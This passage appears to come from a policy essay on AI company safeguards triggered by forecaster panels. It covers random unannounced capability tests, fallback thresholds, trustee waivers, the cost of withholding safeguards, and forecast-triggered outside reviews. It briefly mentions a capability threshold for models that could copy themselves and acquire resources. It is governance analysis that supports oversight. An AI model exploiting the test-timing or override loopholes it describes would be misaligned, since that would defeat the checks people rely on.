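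Acting on the panel's forecast should not make it wrong. Most of the safeguards here make a model harder to steal or misuse without making it less capable, so the testers can check the forecast whether or not the safeguards are in place. This avoids much of the problem of warnings that prevent what they warn of. Restricting access could slow the company's researchers slightly, and forecasters should allow for that.

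The problem would return if the commitment were to pause development, since a pause could prevent the capability the panel forecast. The company could instead ask the panel how well its models will do in a test held before a pause could affect the result. But a test next month is only a rough guide to what models will be able to do in a year.

### Random tests, fallbacks and overrides

A company that knew when the testers were coming could hold back its strongest model until they had left. The testing body therefore draws lots each month, with a one-in-four chance of an unannounced test, and always holds a final test before a question closes. The random tests are also used to score short-term forecasts. Each month, panel members predict how many of the ten projects the best model could complete that day. They are paid only if a test takes place, but at four times the usual rate, so honest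 forecasting earns as much on average as it would if the testers came every month. This applies Chen and colleagues' weighting to the tests, not to the safeguards.

The tests take a lot of work because the testers need new projects each time and have to know that each one would take a skilled team a month. If human teams complete every project first, an average of three random tests a year requires 30 team-months of work.

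The tests also provide a fallback. If a model completes five of the ten projects, all the safeguards apply, whatever the panel has forecast. A forecast can trigger them earlier, but someone who pushes it down can delay them only until that point. By then, however, the model may be less than six months from completing eight projects. To avoid reaching eight without safeguards, the company would have to stop using the model for research until they were ready. A company worried about its rivals would probably resist this requirement most, since it brings back a version of the unilateral pause that Anthropic abandoned.

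Somebody must be able to overrule a forecast that is plainly wrong. At Anthropic and OpenAI, executives usually have the final say, but they have an interest in the outcome. In this design, executives may add safeguards whenever they like, but only a group of trustees with no shares in the company may waive them. The trustees must publish their reasons within two weeks, and a waiver expires after 90 days unless they renew it. These rules make it harder to override a forecast for convenience, but they also give interested parties a new group to lobby. The trustees may know less than the executives, and the arrangement offers little protection if the executives can replace them.

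The company could also escape the commitment by rewriting it. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Many of the changes were clarifications or improvements, and a company needs to correct bad rules. But it should announce any weakening of the trigger in advance and let it take effect only after the questions already open have closed, even though it may then have to follow a flawed rule for up to a year.

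### Why the company can't leave the safeguards to chance

The company can test whether a model has a dangerous capability without leaving it unprotected, but it would have to withhold safeguards to find out how much harm the model would cause without them. To score forecasts of that harm by Chen and colleagues' method, it would sometimes have to withhold safeguards when the forecasters thought they were most needed.

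Suppose a model that can automate research has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of harm if the company leaves it unprotected. If forecasters put the chance of such a model at 90%, withholding the safeguards costs society $900 million on average. A rule that withheld them 1% of the time would cost an average of $9 million per decision. Withholding them one time in a million would reduce that to $900, but whenever the company did withhold them, it would have to multiply forecasters' scores by a million, which would turn a $20,000 payment into $20 billion.

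Hudson points out that human decision makers often can't commit to taking sufficiently bad actions at random. In this example, the board would have to leave a probably dangerous model unprotected if the random draw required it, and a regulator would have good reason to stop the board. Applying safeguards at random when the forecast is low would be much more acceptable, because the company risks only $60 million. Doing so could show what the safeguards cost in practice, but not what would happen without them when the danger is high.

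### Using forecasts only to prompt a review

A company could instead promise that a high forecast will lead to an outside review, and let the reviewers recommend what to do. Anthropic made a similar change in 2024 to its threshold for models that could copy themselves and acquire resources on their own. Reaching the threshold had automatically required stronger safeguards, but Anthropic no longer thought those abilities alone justified them, so it made the threshold a "checkpoint" that prompts further evaluation and faster preparation.

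The main advantage of a review is its low cost, which lets the company set the threshold much lower. Suppose a review costs $1 million. A perfectly reliable review would save the company $140 million if the capability was coming, so it would be worthwhile at any forecast above about 0.7%. Real reviews are far less reliable, but a threshold of 10% would still be reasonable. In the panel of eleven, whose honest forecasts ranged from 22% to 45%, two liars could bring the median below 30%, but it would take six to bring it below 10%. An advocate could more easily cause an unnecessary review, but that would waste only $1 million, and the reviewers could discover the mistake.

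Reviewers can also consider what a single probability leaves out, such as whether the test still measures the right thing. And because a pooled forecast would start the review, outsiders would have to examine the company's model even if the company had not concluded that the model had crossed a threshold.

However, the company may ignore the reviewers or give them too little information, and reviews can be slow. METR published its doubts about Anthropic's July models on 5 November, nearly four months after the date its assessment covered. If safeguards take six months to build, a delay like that uses up much of the warning a forecast provides.

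A deadline and a default outcome would help. Anthropic's policy already asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days. The company could promise that the safeguards will begin after 30 days unless the reviewers publish a reasoned case against them. Executives who wanted to avoid the safeguards would then have to give the reviewers enough evidence to make that case, and could no longer benefit from keeping the reviewers waiting.
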